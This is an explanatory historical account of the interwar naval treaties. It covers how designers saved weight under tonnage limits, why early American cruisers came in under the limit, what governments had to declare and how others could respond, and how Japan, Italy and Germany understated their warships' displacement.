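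Stronger steel allowed thinner plates only where strength determined the thickness. Elsewhere, plates had to be thick enough to allow for rust and to resist buckling, since the stronger steel was no stiffer than ordinary steel. According to the 1929 analysis, stronger steel, finer calculation and smaller safety margins might together save 500 to 600 tons in a 10,000-ton ship. American designers found smaller savings in the *Brooklyn* class of cruisers. *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005) reports an estimate of 280 tons from better steels and from running the main stiffeners along the hull instead of across it.

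Aluminium weighs about a third as much as steel but is weaker, so parts made from it must be thicker. Replacing 100 tons of steel lockers, ladders and partitions might save 50 tons. Japan used light alloys more boldly, in the superstructure of the cruiser *Mogami*.

Designers could not easily combine these savings, because high-strength steel and aluminium were very hard to weld at the time. Britain relied on both materials in the 1920s, and its navy built no welded warships in that decade. Brown also blames conservative shipbuilders, the depression and rules about which trade could do which job for the lack of welding. Japan welded high-strength steel in *Mogami*, and the hull cracked.

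### Steam and diesel engines

Steam at higher pressure and temperature carries more usable energy per pound, so smaller boilers can supply the same power. Reduction gears also let a small turbine spin fast while the propeller turns slowly. A blog post, *I was looking at D.K. Brown's book* (2004), converts Brown's figures for British machinery into horsepower per ton. The battlecruiser *Hood*, a 1916 design, had 34, and the *King George V* battleships of the Second World War had 60. Among cruisers, *Kent* had 43.7 in the 1920s and *Amphion* had 55 about a decade later. At *Amphion*'s rate, *Kent*'s 80,000-horsepower machinery would have weighed about 375 tons less.

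Destroyers showed no such progress. A 1915 design produced 68 horsepower per ton, and a 1938-39 design produced 67. The larger ships were partly catching up with weights that destroyer builders had already achieved.

Germany went furthest with high-pressure steam, which its navy adopted partly to free tonnage for other uses, according to NavWeaps. The American navy also raised its steam pressures, though not as far. *American chief Bureau of Engineering Bowen claimed less weight of boilers* (2016), citing a Dutch naval magazine, reports that in 1937 Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, the head of the navy's Bureau of Engineering, announced a saving of 400 tons in a battleship. That was enough for another 16-inch gun, 1.5 knots more speed or better protection. Smaller boilers also let designers separate the engine rooms in the last two *Brooklyn*-type cruisers, so that one hit was less likely to stop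 the ship. The thesis *Too Far on a Whim to Walk Back on a Hunch* argues, however, that the programme's production and training problems helped to slow American operations in the Pacific during the war.

Germany chose diesel engines for *Deutschland*, which carried six 11-inch guns on a declared 10,000 tons, though the ship was actually heavier. Journalists credited much of this armament to the engines. The 1929 analysis put the engines alone at 17 pounds per horsepower and the complete plant at about 34, the same as the steam plant of an American light cruiser, so the diesels saved little machinery weight. The ship saved weight by having about half a cruiser's power, which gave it a speed of 26 knots instead of 32 or more. The analysis estimated this saving at 1,000 tons, though at its own figure of 34 pounds per horsepower the saving works out to about 800.

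The diesels' real advantage was that they used less fuel. By the same analysis, they burned about 0.45 pounds of oil per horsepower each hour, against 0.8 for the steam cruisers then being built. A voyage of 10,000 miles at 20 knots takes 500 hours. If *Deutschland* needed 25,000 horsepower at that speed, its diesels would burn about 2,500 tons of oil, and steam engines nearly 4,500. But the diesels made the ship noisy, and it vibrated at full speed, according to Navypedia, an online reference on warships.

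### The weak incentive to save fuel

None of those 2,000 tons of oil counted towards standard displacement, though the steel around it did. In the earlier example of two cruisers, 1,800 tons of extra oil required 300 tons of extra hull and machinery, so a designer had to cut six tons of oil to gain one ton for guns or armour.

This could make the worse power plant look better. Suppose one plant weighs 1,600 tons and needs 2,400 tons of oil for a given range, and another weighs 1,800 tons and needs 1,700. The second makes the loaded ship 500 tons lighter, before any saving in tanks. But the treaty didn't count the oil, so under its rules the second plant adds 200 tons of machinery and saves only about 117 tons of hull. A designer short of tonnage would therefore choose the first.

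Navies had a separate reason to save fuel, because doing so increased a ship's range. TIME reported the American navy's claim that its new turbines used up to 35 per cent less fuel and added up to 1,000 miles to a ship's range. *The Development and Maintenance of Post-War Naval Machinery* acknowledges that British ships burned considerably more fuel than American ones except at full power, and attributes this to a policy of fitting machinery that the fleet could maintain with its own men and equipment. The treaty's definition seems to have had little influence on either navy's choice of machinery.

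### Armour that carries load

Builders usually bolted armour to the outside of a finished hull, where it added weight but little strength. The British cruiser *Arethusa*, completed in 1914, had a belt of high-strength steel riveted into the side as part of the hull. Japan's Hiraga Yuzuru took the idea further in *Yubari*, an experimental cruiser completed in 1923, which carried six 5.5-inch guns on about 3,300 tons. According to Navypedia, Hiraga used the ship to test whether the hull could make up a smaller share of a ship's weight without losing strength, before building larger cruisers the same way.

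An armor belt that serves as the ship's side needs no plating behind it, and no bolts or wooden backing. By a rough calculation, a belt 1.5 inches thick, 200 feet long and 13 feet high on each side weighs about 142 tons, and half-inch plating behind it would add another 47 tons.

Structural armour can also help the hull resist bending in waves. A hull bends like a beam, with the greatest stress at the deck and the bottom and almost none at a level in between. A strip of steel adds stiffness in proportion to the square of its distance from that level, so a strip 15 feet away adds nine times as much as the same strip 5 feet away. An armoured deck therefore helps more than a belt. Sims and colleagues think that *Arethusa*'s belt, which lay near the level of least stress, saved more weight in bolts and backing than in structure.

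### Fewer turrets and a shorter armoured length

Each turret stands over its own magazines, which need thick armour around them. Suppose removing a battleship's fourth turret shortens the armoured part of the hull by 50 feet. With a 12-inch belt 20 feet high on both sides and a 6-inch deck 90 feet wide, that saves about 930 tons of armour, not counting the weight of the turret itself.

The Americans did this on a smaller scale between their first two classes of treaty cruiser. *Pensacola* had ten 8-inch guns in two twin and two triple turrets, and *Northampton* had nine in three triples. France went further and put eight 13-inch guns in two quadruple turrets in the battleship *Dunkerque*. An entry in the U.S. Naval Institute's 1938 essay contest claimed that nine 16-inch guns in three triples would save about one turret's weight compared with the older *Maryland* class, with eight guns in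 four twins. That is probably an overestimate, since a triple turret weighs much more than a twin, but the shorter armoured length was a real gain. The drawback was that a single hit could disable three or four guns.

Designers also removed armour from less important parts of the ship. The Americans had done this in battleships before the First World War, putting the thickest plates over magazines and machinery and leaving much of the rest bare. *Kent* had an inch of armour on its side but up to four inches around its magazines.

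Sloping the armour also gave more protection per ton. *Nelson-class battleship* lists a 14-inch belt sloped at 18 degrees for *Nelson*. A shell falling at 15 degrees would have to pass through 14.5 inches of steel if the plate were upright, but 16.7 inches if its top leaned outwards at 18 degrees. The sloped plate must be 5 per cent longer, and therefore 5 per cent heavier, to cover the same height, but it puts 15 per cent more steel in the shell's path.

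### Two French cruisers

*Duquesne* and *Algérie* show what these methods could achieve together. France completed them in 1928 and 1934, with the same number of guns and nearly the same standard displacement. A French construction plan, *Algérie* (1930), labels the later ship "10 000 t W", where the W evidently stands for Washington.

| | *Duquesne* | *Algérie* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement, long tons | 10,000 | 10,000 |
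| Main guns | eight 8-inch | eight 8-inch, of a longer model |
| Weight of protection, metric tonnes | 430 | 2,657 |
| Share of standard displacement | 4 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Engine power, horsepower | 120,000 | 84,000 |
| Speed, knots | about 34 | about 31 |

The protection weights come from Navypedia. According to NavWeaps, the longer gun was in doubt until the naval historian John Jordan recently found new evidence for it.

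Protection rose by about 2,190 long tons, but only part of that reflects better engineering. If British machinery weights are a fair guide to French ones, accepting a slower ship with 36,000 less horsepower saved about 820 tons at *Kent*'s machinery weight per horsepower, over a third of the increase. Building the remaining 84,000 horsepower at *Amphion*'s rate saved another 395 tons. On this estimate, nearly 1,000 tons came from the hull, fittings and everything else.

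The comparison also overstates the progress made by *Algérie*, because *Duquesne*'s designers chose speed over armour and could have protected the ship better in the 1920s. *Algérie* carried a little over 1,000 tonnes more armour than its immediate predecessors. According to Navypedia, it was also no slower than the earlier *Suffren* class, despite having less power, because it had a better hull form. The added armour, about a tenth of the ship's displacement, is therefore a safer measure of technical progress.

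### What the savings cost

Light structures left less margin for error. Sims and colleagues describe heavy vibration and weak sternposts in the first American treaty cruisers, and hull damage when all three guns of a turret fired together. Stiffening cured the vibration but added back some of the weight saved. In the *Brooklyn* class, the designers deliberately accepted higher stresses in the hull.

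Crews did not always lose space. The *Northampton* class gave each man about 15 per cent more room than *Pensacola* and replaced hammocks with bunks, partly because too many sailors were deserting. The lack of spare tonnage for later equipment was harder to avoid. The old British cruiser *Vindictive* was only four tons under the limit and could not legally have added one more large anti-aircraft gun without removing something else. A new ship built to the limit had the same problem from the start.

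The tonnage limit still restricted fighting power despite these techniques. A 10,000-ton cruiser in 1934 was much weaker than a 15,000-ton ship of the same date would have been, and a technique that every navy could copy did not by itself favour any of them. But the techniques weakened the link between tonnage and cost. According to the 1929 analysis, *Deutschland* would cost two or three times as much as a light cruiser. Another American writer, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute after the London treaty, complained that limiting cruisers had created an expensive new type and would "increase naval expenditure all along the line".

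Although they had the richest navies, Britain and the United States were slower to weld large warships than Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which completed an all-welded cruiser in 1936. Paying heavily to save weight makes sense only when tonnage is scarcer than money. Germany could build only a few small armoured ships, so each one had to be as strong as possible. In the 1920s Britain and the United States could build as many cruisers as they could afford, and the question in the 1929 analysis was whether either would rather have one *Deutschland* or two ordinary cruisers for the same price. After the London treaty capped their cruiser tonnage in 1930, the Americans tried much harder to save weight, beginning with the *Brooklyn* class.

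## American and British cruisers built below the limit

The Americans and the British both finished their first treaty cruisers below the 10,000-ton limit. The British ships came out about 2 per cent light and the American ones about 9 per cent, and designers could legally have used that weight for armour. The 1935 edition of the Navy Department's *Ships' Data* gives these standard displacements for American 8-inch cruisers, in long tons:

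| Ships | Keels laid | Standard displacement | Below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* class, two | 1926-27 | 9,100 | 900 |
| *Northampton* class, six | 1928 | 9,050 to 9,300 | 700 to 950 |
| *Portland* and *Indianapolis* | 1930 | 9,800 and 9,950 | 200 and 50 |
| *New Orleans* class, first five | 1930-31 | 9,950 to 9,975 | 25 to 50 |
| *Quincy*, *Vincennes* and *Wichita* | 1933-35 | 10,000 (design estimate) | none |

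The first eight ships totalled 72,900 tons, 7,100 less than the limit allowed. The navy had originally planned heavier ships. When it laid down *Pensacola*, Hurd reported in *American Cruisers*, based on official details, that the ship would displace 10,000 tons.

### Margins under a hard limit

A designer's estimate of a ship's weight is always somewhat wrong. Under the treaty, building a cruiser too heavy was much worse than building it too light, because the excess weight could legally make it a capital ship. A cruiser of 9,100 tons was weaker than it could have been, but no foreign government would complain.

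Suppose a design office's weight estimates have a standard error of 400 tons. To keep the risk of exceeding the 10,000-ton limit to about one in forty, the office must aim two standard errors lower, at 9,200 tons. The average ship will then be 800 tons under the limit, even if nobody has made a mistake. If experience reduces the standard error to 100 tons, the office can aim at 9,800 tons for the same risk.

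American designers had good reason to expect large errors in their weight estimates. A 1931 article for the U.S. Naval Institute remarked that the United States had conspicuously abstained from building cruisers after the war. Its newest cruisers, the *Omaha* class, displaced 7,050 tons, so the designers had to scale up the weights from that class by more than 40 per cent. They also used more welding and aluminium than before.

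The early American sketches were too heavy, even one from November 1923 that had almost no armour (Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"*). It had twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots, and was also too costly. Around January 1925 the navy's constructors drew a version with nine guns and a speed of 32.8 knots, Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 8*, to show the General Board what it would take to limit size and cost. *Pensacola* ended up with ten guns, a designed speed of 32.7 knots and thin armour. In reducing the weight, the designers had cut more than they needed to.

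Builders then had an incentive to make the ships even lighter than the designers' excessive margin had already made them. According to a newspaper report from Washington, *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, the navy offered bonuses for saving weight. Workmanship clearly made some difference. Newport News finished two *Northampton*-class ships, *Augusta* and *Houston*, at 9,050 tons each, while the navy's own yard at Mare Island finished their sister *Chicago* at 9,300. But another navy yard, Puget Sound, also achieved 9,050, so the bonuses may not explain the difference.

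The eight light ships were built to two designs. The navy repeated the mistake in the second because it ordered that class before it could weigh a finished ship of the first. It laid down all six *Northamptons* between March and September 1928, but the first treaty cruiser to be finished, *Salt Lake City*, was not ready until December 1929. By September 1930, when work began on the *New Orleans* class, the navy had five completed ships to learn from.

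### What 900 tons could have bought

*Pensacola* had side armour 2.5 to 4 inches thick and deck armour of 1 to 1.75 inches. If the armoured part of the ship was 300 feet long, adding 2 inches to a belt 13 feet high on both sides would have taken about 285 tons. The remaining 615 tons would have added nearly 2 inches to a deck 60 feet wide over the same length, more than doubling its thickness. But the ship could not have carried all of this weight so high up, because it was already top-heavy and rolled badly.

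The *New Orleans* class gives a better idea of what was possible. Each ship had the same nine 8-inch guns, 107,000 horsepower and designed speed as the *Northamptons*, in a hull 12 feet shorter, but weighed about 900 tons more. Four extra 5-inch anti-aircraft guns account for a little of the increase, and most of the rest probably went into protection. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected* reports that the later ships had a deck meant to stop 8-inch shells, and that senior officers called the first eight "tinclads".

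The navy could not recover the lost tonnage by building another 8-inch cruiser, because the London treaty allowed it only eighteen. The eighteen would total 172,425 tons, against an allowance of 180,000. The treaty's transfer rule did not allow the navy to transfer the lost tonnage to 6-inch cruisers, although the newspaper thought this debatable.

Both *Pensacolas* were well under the treaty limit, which left room for additions. The US Navy put eight machine guns on each ship in 1934 and removed their torpedo tubes by 1936. It had also approved four more 5-inch guns for each ship in 1933, but the money did not arrive until 1938.

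### The British *Kents*

British designers came closer to the limit at the first attempt. Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Kent (1926); Warship; Cruiser* gives *Kent* as 9,750 tons, and other published figures for the class as built go up to about 9,850. The First Lord's figure of exactly 10,000 tons for the sister ship *Suffolk* was probably a rounded or design figure. The British had an easier starting point than the Americans because their *Hawkins* class was already almost the size of a treaty cruiser.

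The British were still very careful about weight. The navy completed the *Kents* without catapults, and with single light anti-aircraft guns instead of the eight-barrelled mountings in the design. British Official Wireless' *Last of Treaty Light Cruisers* reported in 1930 that the ships exceeded their designed speed of 31.5 knots. Their light loading may have helped.

By the mid-1930s the British ships were between 150 and 250 tons under the limit, and their designers expected to save about 200 tons more. They used this weight for heavier anti-aircraft guns, hangars in some ships, and a belt 4.5 inches thick and 6 feet deep over the machinery. A belt 200 feet long on each side would have weighed nearly 200 tons. The work seems to have used up more than the margin, which had looked wasteful in 1928. The naval historian H. Trevor Lenton estimates that none of the rebuilt ships stayed within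 the limit, and puts *Kent* at about 10,600 tons. Leo Marriott, another historian, gives 10,300 and writes that the five naval powers unofficially accepted up to 300 tons of excess after a refit.

Britain also deliberately built two cruisers well below the limit. A press report of December 1928, *Smaller Ships*, called the 10,000-ton ships unsatisfactory and predicted that the new 8,400-ton type would cost only 75 per cent as much. Estimates the next year were £2.18 million for the larger type and £1.8 million for the smaller. By these figures, the smaller ship cost 83 per cent as much for 84 per cent of the tonnage, so the saving came only from its smaller size.

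### Allowances the United States did not use

The American navy was also far below the fleet totals that the 1930 treaty allowed it, and design margins had almost nothing to do with this. In early 1932 the navy secretary told Congress how much new tonnage the navy would need to fill its allowances by the end of 1936 with ships not yet old enough to replace. Andrade gives his figures, shown here beside the treaty allowances:

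| | Allowance, tons | New tonnage needed | Share of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 55,200 | 41 per cent |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 73,000 | 51 per cent |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 133,500 | 89 per cent |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 25,630 | 49 per cent |
| Total | 481,200 | 287,330 | 60 per cent |

Although the destroyer figure is low, the navy planned to keep 165,000 tons of destroyers, including 15,000 tons transferred from its unfilled cruiser allowance. But most of these ships dated from the First World War and would soon be due for replacement.

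This table omits the 8-inch cruisers because the treaty limited how quickly they could be built. An Act of February 1929, quoted in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Contract for the Construction of Indianapolis, Light Cruiser No. 35* (1929), authorised fifteen more cruisers, five in each of three fiscal years. The navy had ordered seven by the summer of 1931, which made fifteen with the first eight. The London treaty then barred it from laying down the sixteenth before 1933, the seventeenth before 1934 and the eighteenth before 1935, and the navy began one in each of those years.

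Money was the obstacle for the other types. After the treaty, the navy scrapped or laid up old ships, and Time's *Army & Navy* put the savings at $3.4 million in the first fiscal year and $7.8 million in the second. Filling the allowances would have cost far more. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill to build about 240,000 tons for more than $500 million, but Congress did not act on it. In January 1932 Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, proposed a bill for 120 ships at more than $616 million. His committee approved it, but it never reached the floor. The Senate passed a similar bill in May by 44 votes to 21, but the House ignored it.

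President Hoover did not support these bills. Andrade writes that Hoover hoped the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932 would reduce navies further, and saw the navy as a prime target for spending cuts during the depression. In September 1931 Hoover announced that he would slow the current building programme and cancel the next year's. After seeing him that month, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters, "No wars are on now and no wars are in sight." The Japanese army attacked in Manchuria six days later.

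### The programmes of 1933 and 1934

Franklin Roosevelt's administration funded warships as public works. On 16 June 1933, Roosevelt allotted the navy $238 million for ships under the new National Industrial Recovery Act. The navy soon ordered two carriers, twenty destroyers, four submarines and several cruisers. A House committee calculated that nearly 90 per cent of the money would go to wages.

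Even so, Senator David Walsh told the Senate in March 1934 that the United States would be 102 ships short of treaty strength in modern ships at the end of 1936. Britain would be 64 short and Japan would have its full allowance. The Vinson-Trammell Act, which Roosevelt signed on 27 March, was meant to close this gap. It authorised:

- one carrier of 15,000 tons
- 99,200 tons of destroyers
- about 35,500 tons of submarines
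- replacements for ships of every type as they became too old

The Act also capped private shipyards' profits at 10 per cent and let the President suspend building if governments agreed on new limits. It provided no money, so Congress still had to vote funds for each group of ships. Its supporters expected most of the programme to be complete by 1942, more than five years after the allowances expired.

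### The price of caution

The first eight American cruisers were a combined 7,100 tons below the treaty limit. In 1932 the navy secretary asked for about forty times that tonnage. The unused tonnage mattered more than this comparison suggests, because the eight ships had too little armour. The Naval Institute's critic wrote that treaty cruisers "cannot long survive contact with each other", and another 900 tons each might have made these ships less vulnerable.

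The unfilled allowances had a larger effect on the balance with Japan. By Andrade's figures, Japan had 318,213 tons of modern cruisers, destroyers and submarines in commission in February 1932, and the United States had 283,070. The London treaty allowed Japan 70 per cent of the American tonnage in these types, but Japan had 112 per cent.

Some American naval officers blamed the treaties for their navy's weakness. Andrade disagrees, arguing that Congress and the public would probably never have paid to complete the 1916 battleship programme. Even if they had, he thinks, Japan would have built well above the 5:3 ratio set by the Washington treaty. Nobody can test this, but the votes of 1930 to 1932 support it, since a Congress that would not pay for the ships a treaty allowed was unlikely to pay for an unlimited race. The 1930 treaty also held back Britain and Japan while leaving the United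 States room to grow, which Andrade calls a missed opportunity.

When the Americans started building in 1933, Japan responded that July by announcing another carrier, another light cruiser and seven more destroyers. Britain asked the United States to suspend its new 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns if Japan would do the same, and warned that it would otherwise have to build such ships too. The United States refused because the treaty allowed them, and it had nine by 1940. Japan had helped start this competition, since by early 1932 it was already building two light cruisers of 8,500 tons each. The treaty prevented a similar race in 8-inch cruisers while it lasted by limiting how many each navy could have.

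## What governments had to declare and how others could respond

The duty to report new ships grew with each treaty. The 1922 treaty required a few figures on the largest ones. By 1936 the parties had to give each other a detailed description of almost every warship four months before they began to build it.

### The duty to report

The 1922 rules below come from the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, and the later ones come from the texts on NavWeaps.

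| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships covered | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines, except small exempt ships | All of these types |
| When | "Promptly", for each new ship to be laid down and again on completion | Within a month of laying the keel, and within a month of completion | A yearly programme by the end of April, particulars at least four months before laying the keel, and again within a month of completion |
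| Figures | Standard displacement, length at the waterline, greatest beam (width) and mean draught | The same, with the ship's type and largest gun | The same, with engine power, speed, machinery, fuel, guns, torpedo tubes, aircraft and minelaying |

The 1922 rules limited cruisers to 10,000 tons but did not require a government to report the ones it built for its own navy. Article XVI did require a party to report warships of any type that it built for a country outside the treaty, so Britain had to report a cruiser built for a South American customer but not its own *Kent*. The United States likewise did not have to report the tonnage of *Salt Lake City*, which it finished in December 1929. The 1930 treaty extended the reporting requirement to new cruisers that governments built for their own navies, though it bound France and Italy only if they ratified it.

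The 1936 treaty added a waiting period, which gave the other parties time to alter their own plans. A government could not lay a keel until four months (of thirty days each) after the other parties had received both its yearly programme and the ship's particulars. An important change to the design restarted the wait. For example, if the other parties received both documents on 30 April, the government could lay the keel at the end of August. If it then reported a heavier design on 1 August, it had to wait until the end of November.

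Each January, the parties also had to report any important alterations to finished ships that changed the declared figures. If a refit took one of the British *Kents* above 10,000 tons after the treaty came into force, Britain should have told the others. The other governments had to keep such reports confidential until the government that sent them chose to publish them, so journalists and naval annuals could not check the figures before then.

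### Checking the tonnage against the dimensions

A report that gave length, beam and draught as well as tonnage allowed a rough check. The three dimensions describe a box around the underwater hull. The share of the box that the hull fills is its block coefficient, and since a long ton of seawater occupies 35 cubic feet:

displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

Suppose a government reports a battleship of 35,000 tons that is 700 feet long, 105 feet wide and 28 feet deep in the water. A solid box of seawater that size weighs 58,800 tons, so the hull must fill about 60 per cent of it. If a foreign designer would expect 55 to 62 per cent, the ship could weigh between 32,300 and 36,500 tons. The designer could therefore detect an error of 8,000 tons but not one of 1,000.

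Calculating a ship's displacement from its declared dimensions would work only if those dimensions were true. A government could disguise a 43,000-ton ship as a 35,000-ton one by reporting the correct length and beam but a draught of 26 feet instead of 32. Draught was the easiest of the three to falsify, because governments had to report it at standard displacement, a condition in which no ship went to sea. At *Nelson*'s rate of 125 tons to the inch, 4,000 tons of fuel would put a ship 32 inches deeper than its reported draught. An observer in harbour would have to know how much fuel was aboard before concluding that the report was false.

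The engine power and speed that governments reported after 1936 were less useful for detecting an understated displacement. By a common rule of thumb, a ship 23 per cent heavier than declared needs about 15 per cent more power for the same speed, but a less efficient hull could also explain the extra power.

### No inspection

None of the treaties let one party measure another's ship or specified how the owner should measure it. The Admiralty admitted in 1931 that it did not know what weight other navies allowed for a sailor or a shell. The treaties also did not create a body to hear complaints.

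The 1922 treaty was much more precise about scrapping. It listed what a navy had to remove or destroy to make an old ship useless for war, including its guns, ammunition, range-finders and wireless, and allowed six months for the work. Unlike a ship's weight, some of the results were visible to foreigners from the quayside.

Governments did discuss supervision of armies, navies and air forces at the League's disarmament talks. France wanted an international body to supervise any convention. Britain and the United States opposed this in the Preparatory Commission in the 1920s, and the Americans argued that a treaty had to rest on good faith. The League's draft convention of 1930 proposed a permanent commission to study governments' reports and consider complaints, but gave it no power to send inspectors. The United States changed its position in May 1933, when Norman Davis told the disarmament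 conference that it would accept continuous supervision. The conference never produced a convention.

Relying on good faith suited a navy with something to hide. Britain had left 2,870 tons of water out of its displacement figure for *Nelson*. An inspector aboard would have found the compartments for that water and would have had to decide whether it counted.

### Conferences, withdrawal and the escalator clauses

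A government that suspected a false report had few remedies. Under the 1922 treaty it could ask for a conference if a change of circumstances had materially affected its security, but any amendment needed the agreement of all the parties, including the one it suspected. It could suspend most of its obligations if it was at war. Otherwise it could not withdraw until the end of 1936, and any party's withdrawal would end the treaty for all five.

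The London treaties added escalator clauses, which let a party exceed a limit in response to another state's building. Under Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, Britain, the United States or Japan could raise its cruiser, destroyer or submarine tonnage if new ships built by an outside power affected its security. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same category. Article 25 of the 1936 treaty applied when a state outside that treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine above the limits. A party could then exceed the limits after notifying the other parties and consulting them for three months.

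Neither clause covered a false declaration by a fellow party. Article 26 of the 1936 treaty came closest. It allowed a party to depart from its building programme for the year if some other change of circumstances affected its security, but it did not mention the size limits. A signatory that caught another building a 40,000-ton battleship could order more 35,000-ton ships in reply, but the treaty gave it no express right to build a larger one.

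In practice, governments needed little evidence to invoke the 1930 clause. The Auckland Star's *Over Age Warships* (1936) reports that Britain invoked it in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers. The United States followed with the same tonnage, "very reluctantly", according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*. Japan wanted to keep submarines instead, but its automatic right to a proportionate increase covered only destroyers. This is probably why Washington suggested that Japan invoke the clause too.

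An American statement attached to Turner and Dooman's *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* accepted Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines. On 28 December, three days before the treaty expired, Japan invoked the escalator clause for an extra 15,598 tons, as the Evening Post's *Escalator Clause* (1936) reported. The increase was 30 per cent of its submarine allowance.

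### The agreements with Germany

Germany joined the system through separate agreements with Britain. In the *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (18 June 1935), Britain accepted a German proposal to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. Both governments called the arrangement "permanent and definite".

Germany agreed in principle to apply the 35 per cent ratio to each type of ship. Britain was allowed 525,000 tons of capital ships, so Germany's share was 183,750 tons, enough for five ships of 35,000 tons with 8,750 tons left over. The notes provided for adjustments when a figure did not divide evenly. Germany could have up to 45 per cent of Britain's submarine tonnage, or up to 100 per cent after notice and "friendly discussion", if its total tonnage stayed within 35 per cent of Britain's.

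The ratio was only as reliable as the declared tonnages. Five battleships declared at 35,000 tons each but as heavy as *Bismarck* would have totalled about 216,500 tons, or 41 per cent of the British allowance.

A second agreement, signed on 17 July 1937, extended the 1936 treaty's size limits and reporting rules to Germany. It came into force that November together with a similar Anglo-Soviet agreement, according to the Press's *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937). Germany had agreed to sign only if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet government, worried about Japan, did not have to report ships that it built and used in the Far East, and could exceed the size limits there if Japan did, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Treaties* (1937).

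In an article held by Papers Past, the naval journalist Hector Bywater expected the two agreements to "largely eliminate the sinister element of secrecy" from naval preparations. By then, *Bismarck* was already under construction, with a declared displacement of 35,000 tons.

### Japan's refusal in 1938

Japan had no duty to report its ships after 1936, because the old treaties had lapsed and it had not signed the new one. In early 1938 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships above the limits (Hansard, 1938). One member asked about battleships of 43,000 tons. Japan had begun building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November.

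On 5 February the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo delivered notes asking Japan for assurances. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February. If Japan did not provide the requested information and assurances by then, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships beyond the limits. Japan replied on 12 February, declining to provide them and refusing to consult on future limits for tonnage and guns. The Japanese news agency Domei later said that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

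The three governments still had no proof, and Article 25 required an actual ship, or at least an authorised one. In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, the American chargé reported that a French diplomat had told a meeting in London that his government could not confirm that Japan was building above 35,000 tons. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, agreed that there was "no completely convincing evidence", but argued in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that Japan's refusal to give information was itself affecting American security.

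Hull thought Article 26 a safer legal basis, although using it meant reading its words about building programmes as covering ship size too. He gave way to the British preference for Article 25, but in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* he proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the governments no choice but to accept the reports. Britain argued much the same in its notice, published on 1 April, saying that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not say they were unfounded.

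A false assurance might well have worked better for Japan. According to Johnson's telegram, the Japanese ambassador in London had asked what would satisfy Britain. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan had not built ships outside the limits, was not building any and had no present intention of doing so. It also wanted maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and warning of any change. It did not ask for drawings or a shipyard visit, and was willing to keep the figures secret. If Japan had answered "35,000 tons", Britain would have had to accept the figure or, without proof, accuse Japan of lying.

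The Americans did not want a new limit. At the first consultation, on 12 April, Britain and France pressed for one, even if it was high, according to Kennedy's *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. The French feared that without a limit, other European navies would build larger ships of several types. On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. The First Lord told Parliament that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted, and that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938).

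Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day. At about 43,300 tons, *Bismarck* would have fitted under the new limit, but Germany did not correct its declared figure.

Japan's refusal to declare a tonnage led to a higher limit in less than five months, but no government invoked an escalator clause against Germany for declaring a false one. Japan had put its refusal in writing, while a charge of lying needed investigation. The website Navy General Board notes that accusing a country of breaking international law had consequences well beyond naval affairs and required solid evidence. The different responses also reflected the American navy's wish to choose the size of its battleships and Britain's interest in protecting its agreement with Germany.

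In April 1939 Germany ended the 35 per cent ratio and stopped exchanging information with Britain, arguing that such an exchange required "open confidence" (*Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, WW2DB). It kept the limits on ship size, so its battleships still had a maximum tonnage, but it no longer had to tell Britain what they weighed.

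## How Japan, Italy and Germany understated their ships

Japan, Italy and Germany declared at least ten classes of large warship, including *Bismarck*'s, at less than their real weight. The table gives standard displacement in long tons and the limit for a single ship.

| Class, and year of the first keel | Declared | Actual | Excess | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myoko* (Japan), 1924 | 10,000 | about 11,460 | 15 per cent | 10,000, Washington treaty |
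| *Takao* (Japan), 1927 | 9,850 | 10,900 to 11,350 | 11 to 15 per cent | 10,000, Washington treaty |
| *Mogami* (Japan), 1931 | 8,500 | 9,500 as designed, 11,200 as rebuilt | 12 and 32 per cent | 10,000, plus a total for the type, until the end of 1936; then none |
| *Trento* (Italy), 1925 | 10,000 | about 10,340 | 3 per cent | 10,000, Washington treaty |
| *Zara* (Italy), 1929 | 10,000 | 11,330 to 11,710 | 13 to 17 per cent | 10,000, Washington treaty |
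| *Littorio* (Italy), 1934 | 35,000 | about 40,100 | 15 per cent | 35,000, Washington treaty, until the end of 1936 |
| *Deutschland* (Germany), 1929 | 10,000 | about 11,330 on average | 13 per cent | 10,000, Treaty of Versailles, until June 1935 |
| *Scharnhorst* (Germany), 1934 | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20 per cent | 10,000, Versailles; 35,000 from June 1935 |
| *Admiral Hipper* (Germany), 1935 | 10,000 | about 14,000 | 40 per cent | 10,000, agreement with Britain |
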